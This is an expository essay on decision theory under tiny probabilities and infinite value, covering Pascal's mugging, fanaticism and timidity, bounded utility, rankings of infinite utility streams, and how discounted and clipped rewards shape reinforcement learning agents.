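A simpler defense is to be nearly certain that the mugger is lying. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the most promising way to justify refusing to pay. It concedes that an agent whose prior penalizes large payoffs may still take some long shots, and may meet evidence that its actions have large effects. A better prior changes the agent's probabilities, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing what to do.

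### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) avoids doubts about strangers by stating the probabilities. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then with one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

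| Trades made | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so each looks like an excellent deal. But if she makes all 50,000 trades, she will almost certainly die that night.

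If she should accept every trade, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The devil can start from any sure payoff and continue until the chance is as small as he likes. The result is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. This is the view that for any sure payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff so large that getting it with that probability is better than the sure one.

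She can avoid this conclusion in only two ways. She can be timid, refusing at some point a slight drop in probability however much larger the payoff becomes. Or she can deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. If she thinks the first is better than the last, she will trade her way down the list, pay to get the first ticket back, and be ready to start again. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reject transitivity. But Wilkinson points out that the most persuasive arguments for doing so assume several different kinds of value, and here only the number of happy years matters.

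Ordinary caution doesn't avoid the choice either. If an agent's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹² people is as good as saving one for certain, and the same chance of saving more is better. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets agents give small chances less weight than their probability. If the weight is the probability squared, the break-even number is again 10¹². Both agents require a larger payoff than an expected-value maximizer would, but they are still fanatical. Only an upper limit on utility, or a rule that gives some positive probabilities practically no weight, makes an agent timid.

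Timidity can require an agent to reject a trade that looks like an improvement. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer proposes a change that makes it save 10,000 instead, except that in one of every hundred cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. That seems clearly better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If a timid agent thinks no number of lives could justify the drop from 10% to 9.9%, it must reject at least one of the changes. It must then hold that a 0.1% chance of losing one life matters at least as much as a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people.

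### Arguments for fanaticism

Most people who accept fanaticism do so because they already accept expected value theory. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for it from weaker principles. One is that multiplying everything at stake by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose an agent would give up saving one life for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion, but would never give up saving a thousand for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. Multiplying the stakes in the first choice by a thousand gives a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion. The agent would now refuse the gamble, so its preference has reversed.

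The agent could avoid this by refusing to trade even the smallest sure gain for a one-in-a-million chance of any payoff. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where the agent ranks any gain at the higher probability, however tiny, above any gain at the lower one, however large. Wilkinson regards both results as more absurd than fanaticism. The first seems easier to accept, because someone who thinks value has a ceiling already expects very large stakes to work differently from small ones.

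Another argument, from Beckstead and Thomas, is that a timid agent must let events in distant galaxies influence its choices, even though it can't affect them. An example based on a proof by Russell shows why. Someone draws one of four balls from an urn, and the number of happy people in a distant galaxy depends on which ball is drawn. The agent can either create one happy life here for certain or take a gamble that creates five if ball 1 is drawn and none otherwise.

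| Ball | Happy lives far away | Total with the sure life | Total with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose one of four balls is drawn at random to determine whether a distant galaxy contains 0, 1, 2 or 3 lives. One option saves one life for certain, while a gamble saves five lives only if the galaxy is empty. Counting the galaxy, the sure option gives totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and the gamble gives 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the gamble is better by stochastic dominance. If the galaxy is irrelevant to the choice, a 25% chance of saving five lives must also be better than saving one for certain when the galaxy is left out. With a thousand balls, the same reasoning favors a 0.1% chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving one for certain, and adding more balls can make the chance as small as we like. Anyone who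 rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance must therefore say that the galaxy matters to the choice.

### The same principles against it

Russell shows that the principle behind this argument for fanaticism fails when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2ⁿ happy lives if the first head comes on toss n. Let X and Y each have the same odds as W but create one life fewer in every case, so W is better than either. If distant events never matter, then playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there.

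An extra coin toss can link the games. If it lands heads, X creates one life, and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has the right odds, with a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. But together they now always create exactly twice as many lives as W, the same total as two copies of W, even though the pair was supposed to be worse.

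If stochastic dominance holds and only the number of happy lives matters, distant events must sometimes affect which local option is better. A defender of fanaticism can still make the argument by ignoring distant events only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, like the one with the balls. Russell asks what could justify this limit, since the reason for ignoring distant galaxies seemed to apply to every gamble.

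Wilkinson's strongest argument has a similar problem. He imagines an agent who is very uncertain how much good and bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley, with a substantial chance of extreme values in both directions. Adding this uncertainty to both a sure gain and a long shot can make the long shot stochastically dominant. A non-fanatical agent who thinks known past events are irrelevant would prefer the long shot now, while knowing that after enough archaeology she would no longer prefer it, whatever she discovered. Wilkinson thinks no rational agent should be in this position.

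But fanatics end up in it too. Fanaticism implies that some number of lives is large enough for a 1/2 chance of saving them to be better than saving one person. Suppose 3 is enough. Some larger number makes a 1/4 chance better than saving 3, say 13, and a still larger one makes a 1/8 chance better than saving 13, say 105. Now combine these chances into a single ticket:

- a 1/2 chance of saving 3
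- a 1/4 chance of saving 13
- a 1/8 chance of saving 105, and so on forever

The ticket is at least as good as its 1/8 chance of 105 alone, which is better than 13. Similar reasoning shows that it is better than every prize it could pay. In Russell and Isaacs' story, Lin holds a ticket of this kind. If the stranger's ticket had slightly larger prizes than hers, she would prefer it before the draw, knowing she would no longer prefer it once she learned its result.

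Beckstead and Thomas conclude from such tickets that fanatics must reject either case-by-case dominance or the principle that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory, so fanatics can't avoid this choice by weighing risks differently. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows the same conflict with its ticket that an agent would have to prefer to itself.

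Wilkinson has since replied to Russell and to a related objection by Goodsell. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he argues that the premises of the argument from remote events can be defended. Russell doesn't claim that fanaticism is false, but his results remove one of its main attractions, that it seemed to follow from simple principles with no exceptions.

### A ceiling on value

The most direct way to be timid is to bound utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion times as much as saving one life, a chance below one in a trillion never outweighs a life saved for certain. A lower ceiling protects the agent better against muggers but makes it indifferent to large gains sooner.

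Suppose a person's utility has an upper bound, and ten billion years of happy life bring her very close to it. She can choose between two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives her 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives her an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives her an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years bring her close enough to the bound, she should take the first bet, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second removes. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the bound distorts choices unrelated to Pascal's mugging. Ord's 2025 objection to bounded utility applies to cases like this.

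If total value has a ceiling, an agent's best choice can also depend on how many good lives were lived in the distant past. Suppose an outcome with n good lives has utility n/(n + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. An agent can create a million good lives for certain, or take a 10% chance of creating trillions. If nobody else has ever lived, the sure option has utility 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of less than 0.1, so the agent should take the sure option. But if there have already been a billion good lives, utility is within 0.001 of the ceiling. The sure million then adds only about 0.000001, while the gamble adds about 0.0001 in expectation, so the agent should gamble.

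One kind of bounded function avoids this for good outcomes. If utility is −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives, it never rises above zero, and adding past lives multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Russell points out that if we extend the function to bad outcomes by counting unhappy lives as negative, utility falls without limit. The agent would then accept one unhappy life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of 20.

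To avoid fanaticism about losses too, the agent needs a floor. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor harder to believe in than a ceiling, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when it follows many others. An agent near the floor would also take reckless risks, since things could hardly get worse.

An agent with bounded utility may still have to bet on strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid terrible suffering. The citizens can either modestly benefit everyone alive, which helps if the records are accurate, or benefit a few people, which helps only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are accurate, utility is already near its upper bound and the first policy adds almost nothing, so the citizens may have to bet on the conspiracy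 theory.

The main advantage of bounded utility is coherence. It satisfies stochastic dominance, and an agent that uses it never prefers an option when it knows that it will stop preferring it no matter what it learns. Russell notes that bounded utility can also respect the irrelevance of distant events, if the agent caps the value of near and distant events separately and adds the two. But then, once a distant galaxy is good enough, no improvement there could make up for a large loss here. That is as hard to accept as fanaticism for someone who thinks every life counts equally, but it is much less of a problem for someone who doubts that value can grow forever.

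### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had devised the St Petersburg game, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. This would let an agent keep an unbounded utility function and still dismiss the mugger.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is problematic because a probability's size depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten more happy years with probability 1/2, and the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. Those ten years could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If the agent lists them separately, it ignores all of them and sees no value in the offer.

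Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed share of probability at each end, except to break ties. How one describes the outcomes in between then makes no difference. But with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any sure gain, while a chance just below the threshold counts for almost nothing. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

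Ignoring small probabilities causes further trouble when choices repeat. Suppose an agent ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, and someone offers it a dollar to run a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. It accepts, because it treats the risk as zero. If it accepts 20,000 such offers, it earns at most $20,000 and has a 63% chance of dying. If it had considered the offers together, it would have counted the combined risk and might have refused. So the agent needs a way to decide which choices to group together, and the rule doesn't provide one. It could evaluate a plan for its whole life at once, but then a single risk that it used to ignore may count just because it expects to face many more.

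According to Russell, rules that ignore very small probabilities also break the principle that an agent can choose between two options by considering only the cases in which one turns out better than the other. Suppose two options differ only if some very unlikely event occurs, and one of them is then much better. The simple form of the rule treats them as equally good, so the agent may pick the worse one even if the better one costs nothing extra. Using small probabilities to break ties fixes this example, but not one in which the better option costs a cent more.

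### Leaving the choice open

The philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts stochastic dominance as the only requirement on choices under risk. When a sure gain and a long shot at a vast one are considered alone, neither dominates the other, so an agent may choose either. But when the agent is uncertain enough about the rest of the universe, the long shot can come to dominate, as in Wilkinson's example of the Indus Valley. The agent's freedom to choose therefore depends on its beliefs about events it can't affect.

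In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's tickets by denying that a rational person must follow a formal decision theory when the values are huge. He notes that people managed without decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox. This is a reasonable answer to a mugger, whom a person can refuse without a theory, but it is less help to the woman with the devil's ticket, who still has to decide which trade to refuse.

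## How can an agent rank outcomes of infinite value?

The devil's tickets offered enormous but finite numbers of happy years. In a world with infinitely many people, total welfare can be infinite even when every life is ordinary. Suppose each person has welfare 1. The total is then infinite whether a doctor saves a child or lets the child die. The Alignment Forum page *Infinities In Ethics*, by steven0461 and others, gives the example of whales. In an infinite universe there are infinitely many whales whether or not we save the ones on Earth. An agent that maximizes total welfare is therefore indifferent between all acts with finite effects. Nick Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

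An agent can be paralyzed without believing that the world is infinite. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to total welfare being infinite, whichever act it chooses, then every act has infinite expected total welfare. If there might also be infinitely many people with negative welfare, the expected total is undefined.

An agent faces a related problem if it thinks that the world is finite but that one act has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy people. Even if the chance is 1 in 10³⁰, that act has infinite expected value, so it ranks above saving a billion lives for certain. As with tickets for the St Petersburg game, a 1% chance of infinite value has the same expected value as a 99% chance.

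Both problems arise partly because a single symbol, ∞, stands for every infinite total. Most proposals replace it with some finer comparison.

### Pareto against anonymity

A finer comparison should satisfy the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. It should also satisfy anonymity, a form of impartiality in which swapping who gets which level of welfare makes no difference. Adding up welfare satisfies both principles in a finite population, but they can contradict each other in an infinite one.

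Suppose people are numbered by the integers. Everyone from person 0 upward has welfare 1, and everyone else has welfare 0. Then person −1's welfare rises to 1.

| Person | … | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

One person gains and nobody loses, so the second world is better by the Pareto principle. But each person n in the second world has the welfare that person n + 1 had in the first. The same welfare levels have moved one place along the line, so the two worlds are equally good by anonymity.

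Economists usually keep the Pareto principle and weaken anonymity to finite anonymity, which covers only rearrangements that move finitely many people. The shift in the table moves everyone, so finite anonymity doesn't apply to it. But finite anonymity is a weak form of impartiality. It doesn't require the sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … to be equally good, although swapping each person with a neighbor turns one into the other.

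### Why real numbers are not enough

Most of the formal results concern utility streams, which are endless sequences of generations, each with a level of welfare. Economists look for a ranking of streams that is complete (it compares every pair), transitive, finitely anonymous and consistent with the Pareto principle. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function that gives each stream a real number can represent such a ranking, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1.

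To see why, suppose there were such a function W. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃, … For each real number p between 0 and 1, build a stream x(p) in which generation n has welfare 1 if rₙ is less than p, and 0 otherwise. Raise one of the zeros to 1 and call the resulting stream y(p). By the Pareto principle, W(y(p)) is greater than W(x(p)), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

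Now take a larger number q. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so x(q) has a 1 everywhere that x(p) does and in infinitely many other places. By finite anonymity, we can move the extra 1 in y(p) to one of those places without changing the stream's value. x(q) is then better than y(p) by the Pareto principle, so the gap for q lies above the gap for p. No two gaps therefore overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, and fractions can be numbered, so we could number the gaps and, with them, the real numbers between 0 and 1, which is impossible.

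Two streams are close if no generation's welfare differs much between them, and a ranking is continuous if it has no sudden jumps between close streams. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) had earlier shown that when welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking can be continuous, finitely anonymous and consistent with the Pareto principle. This also follows from Basu and Mitra's theorem, because such a ranking would make every stream exactly as good as one in which all generations have the same welfare c, and c would be a real number representing the stream's value.

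A weaker Pareto principle can be satisfied in more cases. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) uses one that requires an outcome to be ranked above another only when no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. The paper proves that a real-valued function can satisfy both this principle and finite anonymity if and only if the possible levels of welfare contain no subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest and no highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition, but the numbers from 0 to 1 do not, because they include …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

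For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi's function first compares how many generations each stream has at level 1, and the stream with fewer ranks higher. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares the counts at level 2, and so on. So a stream with every generation at level 2 ranks above one with a single generation at level 1 and all the rest at level 1,000. If infinitely many generations are at level 1, raising one of them to level 1,000 doesn't change the ranking, and the agent is paralyzed again.

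### Rankings that nobody can write down

An agent could rank outcomes without assigning them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings with all the required properties exist. His proof first ranks one stream above another if reordering finitely many of its generations leaves at least one generation better off than in the other stream and none worse off. This leaves most pairs unranked. A theorem by Edward Szpilrajn shows that the missing comparisons can be filled in consistently, but it relies on the Axiom of Choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many choices without giving a rule for making them. An agent therefore can't use the proof to work out which of two streams is better when the first step leaves them unranked.

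Zame (2007) showed in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that this is unavoidable. For streams of 0s and 1s, suppose we choose two streams by tossing a fair coin for each generation in each stream, and that there is a definite probability that the first is better. Rearranging finitely many generations never changes which stream is better, so by a standard theorem this probability must be 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream is equally likely to be better. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0. Almost all pairs are therefore ties, and we can fix a stream z that ties with almost every other.

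Reversing the welfare of the first generation in a random stream produces another random stream. Almost certainly, then, both streams tie with z, and therefore with each other. But by the Pareto principle, one of them is better. So there can't be a definite probability that the first stream is better, and mathematicians call such a ranking non-measurable.

The axioms used in almost all of economics and classical analysis can therefore neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can prove that any explicitly defined ranking has the required properties. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame's results hold even under a Pareto principle that applies only when every generation is better off.

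Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. He uses an infinite list of dates to divide time into blocks, then compares two streams. The first gives welfare 1 to alternate blocks and 0 to the rest, and the second does the reverse. Under any ranking of the required kind, every such list contains dates whose deletion changes whether the second stream is better. The lists for which the second stream is better therefore form a non-Ramsey set, which no one can construct explicitly. The proof needs only welfare levels of 0 and 1 and a Pareto principle that counts gains by infinitely many generations.

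Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disprove Zame's further claim that any finitely anonymous ranking must leave almost all pairs tied or incomparable, although his other theorems stand. They adjust Svensson's proof so that two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, which means that one stream ranks above the other in almost every pair. An agent still can't use such a ranking, because nobody can say what it recommends.

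A numerical function doesn't guarantee an explicit rule either. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026), which studies rankings with egalitarian requirements, notes that the function may itself depend on the Axiom of Choice.

### Overtaking

If a rule has to be explicit, it must leave some pairs of streams unranked. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, from 1965, compares running totals. Stream x is better than stream y if there is some generation N such that

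x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T > y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T for every T ≥ N.

The streams are equally good if their running totals are equal from some generation onward. This rule ends the paralysis, because saving a child raises the running total by 1 from then on. It satisfies the Pareto principle and finite anonymity. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no real-valued function can reproduce all the rule's comparisons.

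The rule is sensitive to timing. It ranks 1, 0, 0, 0, … above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, though both streams add up to 1, because the second stream's running total never reaches 1. It doesn't rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because their running totals are equal after every second generation. A variant called "catching up" only requires that a stream's running total not fall behind, so it ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

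The rule also needs an order in which to add people up, and infinitely many people might live at the same time. Suppose a policy gives 1 unit to each of infinitely many left-handed people and takes 1 unit from each of infinitely many right-handed people. Under the rule, the policy is an improvement if we list two left-handers for every right-hander, but it makes things worse if we list the same people with two right-handers for every left-hander.

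To apply overtaking to uncertain outcomes, an agent can replace each generation's welfare with its expected welfare. This leads to sensible choices in simple cases, but it can also lead the agent to take a gamble that is certain to turn out badly. Suppose a positive whole number n is drawn at random, with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and generation n then gains 2ⁿ units while generation n + 1 loses 2ⁿ + 1. Every outcome lowers total welfare by 1. But the first generation has an expected gain of 1, the second an expected loss of 1/2, the third an expected loss of 1/4, and so on. The running total of expected gains is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which is always above zero, so the agent takes the gamble.

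An agent that first added up the welfare in each outcome, and then averaged over outcomes, would refuse. So the agent has to decide whether to add over generations or average over outcomes first. With finitely many generations and outcomes, the order makes no difference.

### Expanding regions

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 that space and time could provide the order. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* calls this approach expansionism. In one version, the agent compares the worlds' totals within a bounded region as it grows in every direction. If every planet has welfare 2 in one world and 1 in another, the first world has the higher total in every region that contains a planet. If the worlds differ only in whether one child lives, the world where she lives has the higher total in every region that includes her.

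The starting point can still matter. Suppose people are spaced evenly along an endless line, with welfare 1 to the right of a landmark and −1 to the left. If a region grows equally in both directions from a point 10 places to the right of the landmark, its total welfare stays at about 20 once it extends past the landmark, but if it starts 10 places to the left, the total settles at about −20. An agent that ranks two worlds only when every starting point gives the same ranking can't say whether this world is better than an empty one.

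Under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so the rankings given by a rule that adds up value moment by moment can depend on whose clock it uses. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* offers a version of the rule that avoids this dependence.

A deeper problem is that comparing worlds place by place can give a different ranking from comparing them person by person. Suppose the person at each place k on the line has welfare k. In a second world, everyone lives two places further to the right, and whoever is now at place k has welfare k − 1. Each person is better off by 1 in the second world, even though welfare at each place is lower by 1.

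| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Person 1 has 1 | Person 2 has 2 | Person 3 has 3 | Person 4 has 4 |
| Second world | Person −1 has 0 | Person 0 has 1 | Person 1 has 2 | Person 2 has 3 |

Every person is better off by 1 in the second world, but every place contains 1 unit less. An agent that compares regions prefers the first world, though it is worse for everyone. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, accepts that no theory can always prefer the world that is better at every place and also always prefer the world that is better for every person. He argues that putting people first causes serious problems, including incomparability, and develops expanded addition, a rule for adding up value in regions. Someone who cares about places only because people live in them will find it hard to accept putting places first.

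An agent that is uncertain about outcomes can compare the expected totals in each region. This matters even for ordinary acts, because saving a child also changes the weather, the traffic and who is born later. Suppose that in an endless future these side effects are as likely to be good as bad. The difference in total value between saving the child and letting her die then behaves like a gambler's total in a fair coin-tossing game, which rises above zero and falls below it infinitely often. Neither act's actual total will almost certainly ever stay ahead, so the rule applied to actual totals will rank neither act above the other. But the expected difference is still 1 in every region that includes her, so an agent that compares expected totals saves her.

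In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many rules for ranking outcomes of infinite value let an agent reason as if the finite part of the universe it can predictably affect were all that existed. The infinite remainder cancels out, so the agent does what it would do in a finite world.

### Accepting incomparability

Another option is to use no order at all. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, keeps the Pareto principle and asks for a different kind of impartiality. If one world is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, call this condition permutation invariance. It doesn't require a world to be as good as a rearranged copy of itself, so raising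 person −1's welfare can count as an improvement.

These two principles are incompatible with completeness. Suppose that in world A the even-numbered people have welfare 1 and the odd-numbered people have 0, while in world B the reverse is true. Swapping each even-numbered person with an odd-numbered one turns A into B and B into A. If A were better than B, B would also be better than A.

The worlds can't be equally good either. Let A⁻ be the same as A except that person 2 has welfare 0. A is better than A⁻ by the Pareto principle, so if B were as good as A, it would be better than A⁻. But infinitely many people still have welfare 1 in A⁻, so another rearrangement swaps A⁻ with B, and A⁻ would then have to be better than B. So A and B are incomparable.

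Goodman and Lederman's rule compares two worlds by subtracting each person's welfare in the second from their welfare in the first and adding up the differences. The first world is at least as good if the sum is the same in every order and is either at least zero or plus infinity. They prove that no ranking that satisfies the two principles can compare more pairs of worlds, given two conditions. Each world must contain only finitely many different levels of welfare, and averaging each of two worlds, person by person, with the same third world must not reverse their order. If infinitely many levels are possible, some permissible rankings compare more pairs.

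This rule favors saving the child and any policy that helps infinitely many people and harms finitely many. But if infinitely many people would gain a million units each and infinitely many others would lose one unit each, it does not rank the outcomes. An agent willing to swap incomparable worlds could also trade A for B and then B for A⁻, which leaves person 2 worse off and nobody better off.

Incomparability causes a further conflict when outcomes are uncertain. Divide the people into four infinite groups, and let a fair coin decide their welfare under each of two policies:

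| Group | Policy 1, heads | Policy 1, tails | Policy 2, heads | Policy 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

Everyone has an even chance of 1.1 under policy 1 and of 1 under policy 2, so policy 1 gives everyone better prospects. But if we compare any outcome of policy 1 with any outcome of policy 2, infinitely many people do better in the first and infinitely many do better in the second, so the first is never better than the second. *Share the Sugar* (2024) proves a general conflict of this kind and uses it to argue against incomparability. Anyone who accepts incomparability must give up one of two plausible principles. One is that a policy is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. The other is that a policy can be better only if at least one of its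 possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the alternative.

An agent that applies Goodman and Lederman's rule to each person's expected welfare keeps the first principle and chooses policy 1. An agent that looks only at final outcomes has no reason to choose either policy.

### Hyperreal and surreal totals

Basu and Mitra's theorem rules out real numbers, but not larger number systems. Ord represents an infinite total by the sequence of its running totals. Infinitely many people with welfare 1 give the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, which stands for the infinite number ω. Adding one more such person at the start gives 2, 3, 4, …, or ω + 1. If everyone has welfare 2 instead, the total is 2ω. The agent can therefore see that saving a child adds 1 to an infinite total.

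Two sequences stand for the same number if they are equal from some point on. When two sequences keep alternating in which is larger, ranking them requires a further rule, called a free ultrafilter. It consistently classifies every set of positions as "large" or "small", and two sequences stand for the same number if they agree on a large set. Either the set of odd positions or the set of even positions is large, but not both. For example, the running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the set of odd positions is large, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2. Otherwise, it is −ω/2. So the choice of ultrafilter determines whether a world with welfare levels 1, −2, 3, −4, … is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

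Lauwers also shows that fixing one ultrafilter gives a complete ranking of streams that satisfies the Pareto principle and finite anonymity. But no one can specify a free ultrafilter explicitly, so the agent is no better off than with Svensson's ranking. Ord instead treats a comparison as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter. A comparison of two streams meets this condition exactly when the same comparison holds between their running totals from some point on. Ord's method therefore settles the same comparisons as the overtaking criterion and depends on the order of the people in the same way.

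Hyperreal totals are useful because an agent can do arithmetic with them. A 1% chance of ω is worth ω/100, and a 99% chance is worth 99 times as much. A gamble with a 60% chance of gaining ω and a 40% chance of losing it is worth ω/5, whereas ordinary arithmetic would give infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s, also include infinite quantities of many sizes, and an agent can multiply them by probabilities. They work well if someone has already assigned a value to each infinite outcome, such as heaven in Pascal's wager. But there is no standard way to add up an arbitrary infinite list of surreal numbers, so they don't give the agent a value for a world with infinitely many people.

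### Tiny chances of infinite effects

None of these methods stops a tiny chance of infinite value from outweighing every finite stake. With hyperreal totals, a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ω is worth ω/10³⁰, which is larger than any finite number. Overtaking has the same result if the agent applies it to expected welfare. Suppose one act gives a billion units to the present generation for certain, and another has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of giving one unit to every generation forever. The second act's expected total equals the first's after 10³⁹ generations and exceeds it from then on. The rules for expanding regions and for adding up differences in any order also rank the second act higher.

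Tarsney and Wilkinson describe improbable but possible physical scenarios in which our acts have infinite predictable effects on the far future, and they regard the problems these create as unresolved. In these scenarios, an agent can't reason as if only a finite part of the universe existed, because the part it can predictably affect is infinite.

An agent could keep all the totals finite by weighting people unequally, for instance according to the length of the program that locates them, or by discounting later generations. If each generation counts 1% less than the one before, a unit of welfare 1,000 generations from now counts about 1/23,000 as much as a unit today. The economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Discounting also violates finite anonymity, since swapping the welfare of two generations can change the total.

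## What do buildable agents give up to avoid these problems?

Agents that run on real computers rarely face infinite totals, because their designers limit the rewards and the hypotheses the agents can consider. Each limit removes some problems but makes the agent worse at something else.

### Discounted and clipped rewards

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Most of them multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If no reward exceeds 1, no future can be worth more than

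1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the cap is 100, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one.

The cap requires both discounting and a limit on rewards. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. Even with discounting, a single step could have infinite expected reward if rewards were unlimited, as in the St Petersburg game. With both, a one-in-a-million chance of the best possible future is worth at most 0.0001, so the agent would not give a mugger even 0.001 for it.

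An agent that discounts future rewards nearly ignores the distant future. With γ = 0.99, all reward after step 1,000 is worth at most 0.0043, so the agent would give it up for 0.005 now. If each step takes a second, step 1,000 is only 17 minutes away. With γ = 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its value, but the cap on total discounted reward rises to 10,000, and a mugger's offer can be worth a hundred times as much.

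If the environment gives rewards above 1 or below −1, designers can clip them to 1 or −1. DeepMind did this in 2015 so that one learning method could use the same settings on 49 Atari games with very different scores. An agent with clipped rewards is indifferent between 10 points and 1,000, and prefers a sure point to a 99% chance of 1,000. It would also accept a gamble with a 51% chance of gaining 1 point and a 49% chance of losing 1,000, because it counts the loss as 1.

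### A small class of hypotheses

Limits on reward don't correct false beliefs, but designers can try to do so by restricting the hypotheses an agent considers. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. A longer account, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), appeared in a journal in 2011. Their agent plans by sampling possible futures, and it replaces the universal prior with a mixture of context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits.

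Context tree weighting combines the predictions of all 458,330 context trees that look back at most five bits. It gives simpler trees more weight and updates only six nodes for each new bit, so its prior is easy to compute. A tree with such a short memory is also too simple to contain a civilization that might distort its predictions.

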